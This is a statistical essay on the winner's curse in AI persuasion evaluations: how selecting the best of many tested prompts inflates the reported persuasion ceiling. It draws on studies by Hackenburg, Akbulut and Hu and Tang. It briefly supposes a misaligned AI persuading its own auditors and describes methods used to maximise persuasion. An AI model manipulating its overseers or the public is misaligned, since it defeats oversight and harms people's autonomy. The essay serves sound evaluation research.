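# Reporting the upper limit of AI persuasion without winner's-curse inflation

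## What a persuasion ceiling is and why the best test result misleads

An AI persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how far a conversation with an AI system changes what people think. AI developers, universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these experiments, mostly over text chat with paid volunteers. Because a system's persuasiveness depends heavily on its instructions and training, evaluators usually try many set-ups on different groups of people, and the set-up that moved opinion furthest gets most of the attention. Its score is a poor guide to the system's persuasion ceiling, the most the system can change people's opinions, and can be too high or too low. The winning set-up probably came first partly by luck, so its score is likely to be higher than its real effect. But somebody with more money or skill than the evaluator might find a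 stronger set-up, and the system could then be more persuasive than the score suggests.

### How a persuasion experiment works

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, used a typical design, with data from December 2024 to May 2025. UK adults rated their agreement with statements of opinion on a political issue from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group chatted with a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with hidden instructions to argue for a particular stance. The chats lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

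The persuasive effect is the difference in mean opinion after treatment between the people who talked to the AI and the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale. If the control group ends at an average of 50 and the AI group at 59, the effect is 9 points. Evaluators need the control group because second ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as people thinking the question over or placing the slider carelessly. The control group drifts too, so subtracting its mean removes the drift. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise. Someone who starts at 80 will probably finish near 80, so adjusting for each person's starting point removes much of the scatter in the final ratings.

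The meaning of a persuasion effect depends on what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had the control group read information cards that favoured one side. An effect in the DeepMind study is therefore what the AI adds to slanted reading material, which is not directly comparable to an effect measured against a neutral control.

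Every such effect is an estimate, because a different few hundred participants would have produced a somewhat different number. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary crowd workers acting as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1, which implies a standard error of about 0.7. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many people. If an evaluator adds set-ups to a test without adding participants, each set-up gets fewer people and its effect is estimated less precisely.

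### Why risk assessors ask for the upper limit

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts (written instructions to the model), further training, tools, or selection among its outputs. An elicitation condition is one tested combination of model, prompt, training method and other settings. The number of conditions grows quickly. In one part of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues applied four training variants to each of two open models and drew each conversation's prompt from a list of eight, which already gives 64 combinations.

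The eight prompts differed enough in their effects to matter. They included storytelling, moral reframing (appeals to the listener's moral values), a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and an instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The facts-and-evidence prompt produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, did worse than the basic instruction. An average over all eight prompts therefore includes strategies that anyone who had read the results would drop.

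This is why a risk assessment needs to consider how the strongest available set-up affects people, rather than the average effect. A political campaign or a fraudster does not choose its prompt at random. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that outside the laboratory, "actors may do whatever they can to maximize persuasion". The later study on expert persuaders mentions disinformation, coercive personalised campaigns and scams, and adds a case in which no human chooses the method: a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend, could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

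Testing every candidate set-up on human participants is expensive, but evidence from Akbulut and colleagues suggests that evaluators may not be able to identify the strongest one reliably by reading transcripts instead. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal under two elicitation conditions. In one, the prompt told the model to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue the goal. In the other, the prompt did not tell it to manipulate and told it not to deceive. Across nine studies and 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative behaviour in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or actions. Evaluators therefore have to rank conditions by measured opinion change, which is noisy.

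### The winner's curse

Suppose an evaluator tests eight prompts that, unknown to the evaluator, are equally persuasive, each with a true effect of 9 points. Each prompt is tested on a few hundred randomly assigned participants. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and although random assignment balances the groups on average, in any one experiment some groups will by chance be more receptive. The prompt shown to the most receptive group might score highest, with an effect of 11 points. The evaluator then reports that this prompt is the most persuasive and that it moves opinion by 11 points. Both claims are wrong, and testing the same prompt again on new people would most likely give a result near 9.

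The experiment was run correctly, and each of the eight estimates was unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The error came in when the evaluator picked one of them because it was high, since estimates raised by luck are more likely to be picked than those lowered by it. This upward bias in the measured result of an option chosen because it measured best is called the winner's curse.

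The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about the sale of drilling rights. Several companies bid for the same tract, which is worth about the same to each. Each company has its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there, and although the estimates may be right on average, some are far too high and some far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid most, so the winner tends to have overestimated. Capen and his colleagues also saw that the problem grows with the number of rivals, and wrote that a bidder who had won against 50 others should feel "ill." *On Competitive Bidding*, a later operations research paper, formalized their hypothesis and found that it held more generally than they had claimed.

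Thaler also recounts a classroom experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The highest estimate can be too high even when the average is too low, so an evaluator who used conservative methods may still report an inflated top score.

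The auction is an imperfect analogy for a persuasion test. In the oil sale, many parties estimate the value of one object, whereas a single evaluator estimates the value of many objects and keeps the best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this second case for organisations choosing among several options. It shows that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. In Thaler's milder version of the auction curse, the winning bidder may still make a profit, but the tract is worth less than the experts said. Similarly, a winning prompt may be good, but not as good as its score.

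How much of a top score is luck depends on how different the options really are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Eight identical prompts are close to the worst case, since luck alone decides the winner. If one prompt is far better than the rest, it will usually win because it is better, and its score will need little correction. The facts-and-evidence prompt in the *Levers* experiments looks like such a case. Its advantage over the bare order was 2.29 points (interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the runner-up's was 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81). Those figures pool large samples from several experiments, and luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap that wide. The best of 64 narrower combinations, each tested on a small share of the participants,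 would not justify the same confidence.

Standard errors do not correct the problem, because they describe the uncertainty of one estimate on its own and ignore that it was chosen from many. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, note that selecting the best policy in a randomised trial, for example, biases the conventional estimate and makes the conventional confidence interval unreliable. Rankings of AI models on standard tests have the same defect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that each model's score is unbiased until someone ranks the models, and that the distortion is worst when many models are separated by small gaps. Keeping the test questions secret does not help, because the bias comes from sampling noise.

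A study of expert persuaders shows how easily the best of many results could mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for individual humans who might rival the AI and estimated a separate effect for each of 318 people. Three of them exceeded the AI's effect at the 5% significance level. If all 318 had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed the same test by luck, so the researchers rightly treated the three as no evidence of a human rival. A reader shown only those three estimates, however, would conclude that a few gifted people can persuade better than the AI.

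### Three things a reported ceiling can mean

So far, "the ceiling" has meant several things at once. A single published figure might estimate any of three quantities, and it is wrong about each in a different way.

The selected condition is the one with the highest measured effect. Its true effect is the average it would show over an unlimited number of new participants from the same population. Readers who want to know what this particular set-up does need the true effect, which the measured effect overstates because of the winner's curse.

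The best tested condition is the one with the highest true effect among those tested. It may not be the selected condition, which has the highest measured effect, because a slightly weaker condition may have had better luck. On average, the highest measured effect overestimates even the best condition's true effect. The best condition's own measured effect is correct on average, but the highest measured effect is never lower than that and is higher whenever another condition gets lucky enough to overtake it. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) states that, for noisy estimates in general, the largest sample average overestimates the largest true mean on average.

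The reachable ceiling is the largest true effect that a specified actor, with stated resources, could obtain from the model, including under conditions the evaluator never tried. In an invented example, an evaluator tests eight prompts and reports a top score of 12 points. The winning prompt has a true effect of 9. Another tested prompt has a true effect of 10 but had an unlucky draw of participants. A well-funded campaign could reach 15 by training the model further.

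| Meaning of "ceiling" | True value in the example | Error in the reported 12 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the selected condition | 9 | 3 points too high |
| True effect of the best tested condition | 10 | 2 points too high |
| Reachable ceiling for the well-funded campaign | 15 | 3 points too low |

The last row is invented, but there is good reason to expect such a gap. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-k re-ranking. They call the resulting gain a likely lower bound because all the candidates at each turn came from a single prompt, and a wider range could probably have done better. They also compared two GPT-4o releases of equal scale that OpenAI had further trained in different ways.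 The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. An evaluator with only the older release could have tried every prompt on the list and still missed that gain. Ordinary settings can also hide considerable ability. In the 2026 study, limiting the AI to replies of human length at human typing speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive.

The two errors can't be relied on to cancel, because they have different causes and remedies. Adding participants to each condition reduces the part of the top score that is due to luck, but it doesn't uncover methods that nobody tested. Testing more conditions may bring the search closer to the reachable ceiling, but it also makes a very high score by luck more likely. An evaluator who corrects the 12 in the example down to 9 has a more accurate estimate for one prompt, but that estimate is further from the answer to the question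 about the campaign.

The reachable ceiling is also undefined until someone specifies who is trying to reach it. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning outsiders cannot change their parameters, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not apply one of their two training methods to many of them. The developer's own staff would not face this obstacle. For an amateur with a chat window and no budget, the ceiling may well be lower than the result of the best condition in the evaluator's test.

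## How large the overstatement is

The expected size of the winner's curse depends on how many conditions the evaluator tests, how much their true effects differ and how noisy each measurement is. An evaluator with rough figures for these can estimate the likely overstatement before recruiting anyone. The basic formula assumes that the true effects and the measurement errors both follow a normal distribution (bell curve) and that every condition gets the same number of participants. Real persuasion tests only approximate these assumptions, and some departures from them change the estimate considerably.

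### Deriving the formula

Suppose an evaluator tests K conditions whose true effects have standard deviation s. Each measured effect is the true effect plus an error, and the errors have standard deviation e, which shrinks as the number of people per condition grows. Because the errors are independent of the true effects, the two variances add. The measured effects are therefore more spread out than the true effects, with a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

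How far will the highest of K scores lie above the average? Imagine drawing K random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping the largest, and repeating this many times. The long-run average of the largest number is κ_K (kappa), the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the average of any ranked draw, and the case of the largest is easy to follow. A particular draw is the largest, with value x, if it lands at x and the other K − 1 draws all fall below x. Any of the K draws could be the largest, so

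κ_K = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ(x) is the normal density at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Computers evaluate the integral numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results: κ_K is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. It grows slowly. Going from 4 draws to 16 adds about 0.74, and adding the same amount again takes 100 draws. A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), is far too high for small searches. For 4 draws it gives 1.67.

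Measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²) instead of 1, so the gap between the top score and the average grows in proportion:

expected top score = average + κ_K × √(s² + e²)

Some of that gap is real. A share s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the scores comes from true differences, and under the normal assumption a condition's true lead over the average is, in expectation, the same share of its measured lead. The rest is luck. This holds for a lead of any size, including the largest, because the evaluator chose the winner from the measured scores alone and knew nothing else about it. The expected overstatement is therefore the excess of the top score multiplied by the noise share:

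expected overstatement = κ_K × √(s² + e²) × e²/(s² + e²)

If the conditions are all equally persuasive, s is zero and the overstatement is κ_K × e. For eight identical prompts κ_K is 1.42, so with a standard error of 1.4 points the top score would be 2 points too high on average, as in the earlier example where a true effect of 9 scored 11. The overstatement falls as the true effects move apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for a simulated choice among three options, with errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the options have equal value, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. At three apart, the decision-maker picks the truly best option 98% of the time.

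### An invented test of 16 prompts

In an invented persuasion test of 16 prompts, the true effects average 9 points with a standard deviation of s = 1.5. Individual opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and each prompt gets 100 people, so the standard error of each measured effect is e = 20/√100 = 2. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the top score averages 9 + 1.766 × 2.5 = 13.4 points. Noise accounts for 4/6.25, or 64%, of the variance in the scores, so about 2.8 points of the winner's 4.4-point lead over the average are luck. The winner's true effect averages 10.6 points.

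These figures are averages over many repetitions of the whole test. In a single test, the overstatement would vary around the average of 2.8 points with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the top score would rarely understate the winner's true effect.

The most persuasive of the 16 prompts has an average true effect of 9 + 1.766 × 1.5 = 11.6 points, about one point more than the prompt that the evaluator typically selects. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse this situation for A/B tests, the randomised comparisons companies use to choose between versions of a product. They show that the top score's error as an estimate of the selected option's effect always exceeds its error as an estimate of the best option's effect by the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the example, the top score is 2.83 points above the selected prompt's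 true effect and 1.77 points above the best prompt's, so the regret is 1.06 points.

An overstatement of 2.8 points is large compared with real improvements in this field. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward models, for example, added an average of 2.32 points for open models. An evaluator who compared the top score from one search with the average score from another could mistake luck for an advance of that size.

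Changing the size of the search changes the top score far more than it changes the winner's true effect. All the figures in this table come from the formula, using the same invented values for the average, spread and individual variation.

| Search | Participants, excluding controls | Average top score | Average true effect of the selected prompt | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts, 100 people each | 1,600 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
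| 16 prompts, 400 people each | 6,400 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 prompts, 100 people each | 10,000 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 prompts, 400 people each | 1,600 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 0.6 |
| 64 prompts, 25 people each | 1,600 | 19.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

Testing each prompt on 400 people instead of 100 lowers the reported figure, and the selected prompt is better because the evaluator picks a strong one more often. Testing 100 prompts instead of 16, still with 100 people each, raises the reported figure by 1.9 points but the selected prompt's true effect by only 0.7, so most of the increase in the reported figure is luck.

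The three searches with 1,600 participants show how misleading a comparison between laboratories could be. The selected prompts have nearly equal true effects, between 10.2 and 10.6 points. But a laboratory that divided its participants among 64 prompts would on average report 19.0 points, while one that tested only 4 would report 10.9. A reader who compared the reported figures directly would conclude that the first laboratory's model was almost twice as persuasive, even if both had tested the same model.

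Quadrupling the number of people per prompt halves the standard error, but in the example it cuts the overstatement by almost two thirds. This is because the top score contains less noise and real differences make up more of the winner's lead. When the leading conditions are practically tied, this second effect disappears, and four times the data only halves the overstatement. Xu and colleagues derive this slower rate for leaderboards of AI models, where near-ties at the top are common. They estimate that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks are overstated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The estimate is 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, which then ranked 173 models on 500 software tasks. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

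### Error in a shared control group

So far e has covered only the error in each prompt group's average. The control group's average has an error too, and evaluators usually compare all the prompts with a single control group. Medical researchers do the same because one control group makes a trial with several treatments more efficient, as *Estimation in multi-arm two-stage trials with treatment selection and time-to-event endpoint* explains.

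Suppose the people in the control group happen to finish 2 points lower than they would in an average sample. Every prompt's estimated effect is then 2 points too high, but the order of the prompts stays the same because the evaluator subtracts the same number from each. The control group's error is as likely to be positive as negative and doesn't affect which prompt ranks first, so it doesn't contribute to the winner's curse.

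Sampling error in the control group makes the winner's effect more uncertain. If the control group also has 100 people, its standard error is 2 points, and the standard error of each effect is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. A 95% interval then extends about 5.7 points to either side of the estimate instead of 4. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce the control group's error, which all the effects share. A control group of 400 people would reduce the standard error of each effect to 2.2.

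Published standard errors for persuasive effects normally include the control group's error, because they describe the difference between two groups. An evaluator who puts them into the formula will overestimate the bias. In the 16-prompt example, using a standard error of 2.8 instead of 2 gives an overstatement of 4.4 points, when the correct overstatement is 2.8 points. An evaluator who subtracted 4.4 would report 9.0 for a winner whose true effect averages 10.6.

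### Skewed effects and unequal groups

The overstatement depends on the shape of the distribution of true effects as well as on its standard deviation, s. Two sets of 16 prompts can both have an average effect of 9 points and an s of 1.5, and with 100 people per prompt the formula gives an overstatement of 2.8 points for both. In one set, 15 prompts have a true effect of 8.6 points and one has 14.8. That prompt usually scores highest because it is the best, and the expected overstatement is less than 1 point. In the other set, 14 prompts have a true effect of 9.6 points and two have 5.0. The two weaker prompts almost never score highest, so chance determines which of the 14 equal prompts does, and the expected overstatement is about 3.4 points.

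Medical trials show the first pattern. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) reports minimal bias in the winner's estimated effect when one treatment is distinctly better than the others. The second pattern is more dangerous for a persuasion evaluator, who may include a few weak prompts for comparison. The weak prompts increase s and make the whole set look more varied, although the prompts with a real chance of winning may hardly differ. Calculating s from the serious contenders alone gives a better idea of the bias, but only if the evaluator chooses them before seeing the scores.

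A winning score tends to be overstated more when it comes from a small group, because small groups have larger sampling error. Suppose that two equally persuasive prompts are tested, one on 100 people and the other on 400. Each will win half the time. When the prompt with 400 people wins, its score is too high by about 0.4 points on average. When the prompt with 100 people wins, the average overstatement is 1.4 points. If there are many equally persuasive prompts, those tested on small groups also win disproportionately often, because their scores vary more and only the highest score wins. A first-place result is therefore especially suspect when the evaluator added the prompt late and tested it on few participants.

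### A check against held-out scores

Testing the formula requires a good measurement of each condition's true effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had such measurements for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They measured accuracy on questions with known answers and did not study persuasion or use human participants, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how many points a persuasion test would be off. But the selection works the same way, with instructions in place of persuasion prompts and questions in place of people.

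Hu and Tang used Alibaba's open Qwen models. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored these on a selection set and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. Most runs had 20 rounds and used the same selection set throughout. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang kept another 600 questions per task out of the selection and used them to estimate how much each version really changed accuracy, with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

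For the first check, Hu and Tang used runs in which they had scored every version on all 600 held-out questions. They split those questions at random 200 times, chose each round's best version on one part and measured it again on the other. According to the formula, the winner's true lead over the average of its round should be s²/(s² + e²) of its measured lead. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, with 8 to 256 questions used for selection, this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the true lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. In the invented persuasion example it is 36%. The agreement is good, but they took s and e from the same data they used for the check, which is easier than predicting a new result.

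Some of the remaining error came from skewed effects. A few rewrites did extremely badly, which increased s and made the scores look more reliable than they were, just as the two bad prompts above did. When Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of held-out effects, the average error fell to 0.034.

Their second check was closer to a forecast. They estimated the average and spread of true effects from a separate pilot, fixed those values before the main runs, and predicted how much the first round's adopted versions would overstate their gains. With 16 selection questions, the average predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 questions the figures were 3.8 and 3.2, and with 256 they were 1.3 and 0.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the prediction was 7.0 points and the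 observed overstatement was 12.9, though that comparison included only four adoptions. The pilot values also had a flaw related to the control-group problem. All the new versions in a round are compared with the same current instruction, so they share the error in its score, which does not affect their ranking. Hu and Tang's pilot calculation subtracted this shared error from the spread along with each version's own error, which removed too much noise and made s too small. They kept the values because they had already committed to them, and disclosed the flaw.

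The predictions also had to account for a second filter, because a loop adopts the best version only if it appears to beat the current instruction. Many versions that are worse than the current instruction pass this test by luck. Without the filter, the predicted overstatement with 16 questions would have been 6.0 points instead of 9.0. Persuasion researchers apply a similar filter if they report a new prompt only when it beats the previous record, and the basic formula then underestimates the overstatement.

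### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses written in advance. They tested a small Qwen model on three tasks and a larger model on one of them, repeating each set-up eight times. When the loops used 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This gap is the error in the final score. The overstatement of the improvement is the gap minus the error in the starting instruction's score on the same questions.

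The starkest result was on Banking77 with 16 questions, where the loops' selection scores rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Sixteen times as many questions should cut the standard error to a quarter. On GSM8K, where few rewrites helped, the gap also shrank to about a quarter, from 19.6 points to 4.9. With the larger model on TREC, where the loops made real gains of 14 to 20 points, it shrank more, from 16.6 to 1.3. Under the formula, too, the gap shrinks more when the options differ a lot than when they hardly differ. But the formula applies to a single choice, and these loops made up to 20 in a row.

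The formula assumes that each choice uses fresh data, and it failed most clearly when the same questions were reused for repeated choices. With 16 questions, the measured gains of versions adopted after the first successful rewrite were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the formula gave 9.7. The error was probably smaller because the current instruction had won partly through luck on those questions, so a challenger had to beat an inflated score. Each adoption still added to the total error. After allowing for the error in the starting instruction's score, the current instruction's score was 7.6 points too high on average over the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high from round 11 onwards.

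Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model study their failures and returns the prompt with the best validation score. Where GEPA's overstatement of its gains was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula gave. In one comparison on TREC with 16 validation questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 45.0 points when the real one was 18.5. The overstatement was 26.5 points, compared with 14.1 from the formula. GEPA uses the same validation questions to admit prompts to its pool and later to pick the winner, so every prompt in the pool has already benefited from some luck. A persuasion team would have the same problem if it kept only promising prompts after a pilot and then counted the pilot participants again in the final ranking.

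For MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, the formula's estimate was too high in one case. On TREC with 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 5.5. Several prompts often tied for first place because there were so few questions, each marked right or wrong. The formula assumes a continuous bell curve, under which ties cannot happen. Average opinion ratings from a hundred people on a 0–100 scale will rarely tie, so this problem matters less for persuasion tests than the reuse of data does.

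## Where selection enters a persuasion evaluation

In the formula for the overstatement, K is the number of results that could have come first. An evaluator who tested eight prompts may also have chosen which model to feature, which country to describe and which measure of opinion change to put in the abstract. Each of these choices multiplies K, so K is then larger than the number of prompts, but few evaluators count them all.

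### The choices behind one figure

The two largest sets of experiments discussed so far offered their researchers very different choices.

| What can be picked | Options for Hackenburg and colleagues (*Levers*) | Options for Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 19 | 1 |
| Prompt | 8 | 2 |
| Training method | 4 for some open models, 2 for closed ones | 1 |
| Issue | 707 political statements | 3 policies per country, 3 health complaints, 1 pair of investment funds |
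| Country | UK | UK, US, India |
| Subgroup | For example, people who disagreed at the start | People who started for or against the AI's side |
| Outcome | Opinion straight after the chat, or a month later | 2 changes of belief, 2 commitments to act |
| Figure for the abstract | Any of the above, in points or per cent | Any of the above, or none |

The *Levers* results on prompts show how luck can enter through one of these choices. In the first of four rounds of conversations, the most persuasive prompt was built from rhetorical techniques in UK parliamentary debates and beat the basic instruction by 1.97 points. In the next three rounds its advantage was 1.11, 0.72 and 1.16 points, and the facts-and-evidence prompt came first each time. The models and issues also changed between rounds, so luck may not explain the whole drop. Still, a team that stopped after the first round would have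 picked the wrong prompt and reported nearly twice its later advantage.

Picking the best issue would be riskier, because a ranking of issues by persuasive effect would mostly reflect noise. The last two rounds had 47,417 participants across 697 issues, or about 68 people per issue, divided among all the models, all the prompts and the control group.

Choosing which subgroup or outcome to report can raise the figure even without luck. Averaged over the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points among all participants and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the statement, who had more room to move. In the first round, GPT-4o's effect was 8.8 points straight after the conversation and 3.2 points a month later. An evaluator who reports the 15.2 or the 8.8 would probably get a similar number from new participants. But readers may apply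 a result for opponents to the whole public, or mistake a change that has mostly faded a month later for a lasting one.

### Counting the comparisons in Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with two prompts, so a quick count would put K at 2. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries and three domains: public policy, finance and health. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. About a third chatted with the model when it was instructed to manipulate, about a third chatted with it without that instruction, and about a third were a control group who read cards instead.

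In the policy studies, participants rated a proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools, and could later sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake real bonus money on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements and were then offered a consultation and a trial that cost part of their bonus.

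The researchers turned each person's answers into yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were a commitment in principle, such as signing the petition, and a commitment of money.

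Two prompts, three domains and four outcomes give 24 comparisons with the cards. Reporting each country separately would give 72. Each country had 14 scenarios, because the AI argued for one side or the other on three policies, three health complaints and one pair of funds. Reporting every scenario separately would bring the total to 336. The questionnaire also measured traits such as familiarity with AI, and splitting participants into two groups by just one of these traits would double the total to 672. Akbulut and colleagues did not search these 672 results for the best one, but someone with the same data could.

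They reported the 24 pooled comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the AI group divided by the odds in the card group. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same in both groups. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model without that instruction.

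| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

An evaluator who wanted a striking figure would choose 4.76 (interval 3.65 to 6.21), while one who wanted a reassuring figure could choose 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93), where the AI strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

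Luck explains little of the 4.76. If we apply the formula to the logarithms of the 24 odds ratios, noise accounts for roughly 8% of the winner's lead, and the corrected figure is about 4.3. The comparison group matters much more. In finance, the manipulative model strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants, while the cards strengthened those of only 17%. In public policy the shares were 56% and 47%, and in health 59% and 58%. Finance had the highest odds ratio because its cards were so weak, even though the AI strengthened the smallest share of beliefs there. Akbulut and colleagues point out the reverse problem in health, where the cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users.

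To guard against false alarms, the researchers first ran 24 overall tests of whether an outcome's frequency differed between conditions or countries. They then compared pairs of groups with the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment, which limits the expected share of false alarms among differences declared significant. After the adjustment, the manipulative model beat the cards on 7 of the 12 combinations of domain and outcome. It beat the other model on only 3, even though 30.3% of its messages in the policy studies contained manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% of the other model's.

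This adjustment helps decide whether a difference exists, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of a difference picked for being the largest.

In comparisons between countries, India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests. These tests pooled the conditions, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or made a commitment, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards. They therefore can't identify the country where the AI was most persuasive. The number of tests is also uncertain. According to the text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant, but the full results list 12 such comparisons, of which 7 were not significant.

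The last choice is which result to headline. The paper's abstract gives no effect size. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, also leaves out all 24 odds ratios. It reports that the AI was least effective on health and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Such a summary avoids featuring an inflated top result, but it doesn't tell readers how large the effects were.

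### When choosing the best is part of the persuader

Some systems choose the best of several options while they are persuading. This doesn't inflate the result, because the choice comes before the measurement and would also happen in real use. For example, the second-best prompt in *Levers* described all the other strategies to the model and let it use any of them. The prompt's 1.37-point advantage over the basic instruction includes any gain from that choice, and a campaign using the prompt would get the same benefit.

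Best-of-k re-ranking builds the choice into every reply. Hackenburg and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They took 56,283 persuasive conversations from their first study.
2. On these conversations they trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to predict from the exchange so far how persuasive the conversation would turn out to be.
3. In the later studies, whenever a participant sent a message, the chat model wrote several candidate replies under the same prompt. There were 12 candidates in the second study and 20 in the third.
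4. The reward model scored every candidate, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The participant never saw the others.
5. The system repeated this at each turn. In a conversation of seven turns with 12 candidates each, it generated 84 replies and sent 7.
6. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had talked to the same chat model without re-ranking.

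The winner's curse does affect step 4. The highest of 12 predicted scores is likely to be too high, because the reward model's errors affect which candidate scores highest. Reporting the predicted scores would have overstated the method's effect. The researchers instead reported people's opinions, which an overoptimistic prediction can't raise. If the reward model picks a poor reply, the participant reads it and the measured effect falls.

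Some participants in the later studies had already taken part in an earlier one. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total but only 42,357 different people. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison, since returning participants were as likely to get the ordinary model as the re-ranked one. Selection would have biased the reported effect upward if the team had built ten reward models, tested them all on people and published only the best result.

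The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, using 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. The gain was 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero. The winner's curse may be part of the reason. How far one person moves in one conversation depends heavily on that person, so the most successful conversations probably include many in which the argument was ordinary but the listener was unusually receptive. The researchers trained the reward model on a much larger set of conversations, so a few lucky ones had less effect on it.

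### Where the 51% comes from

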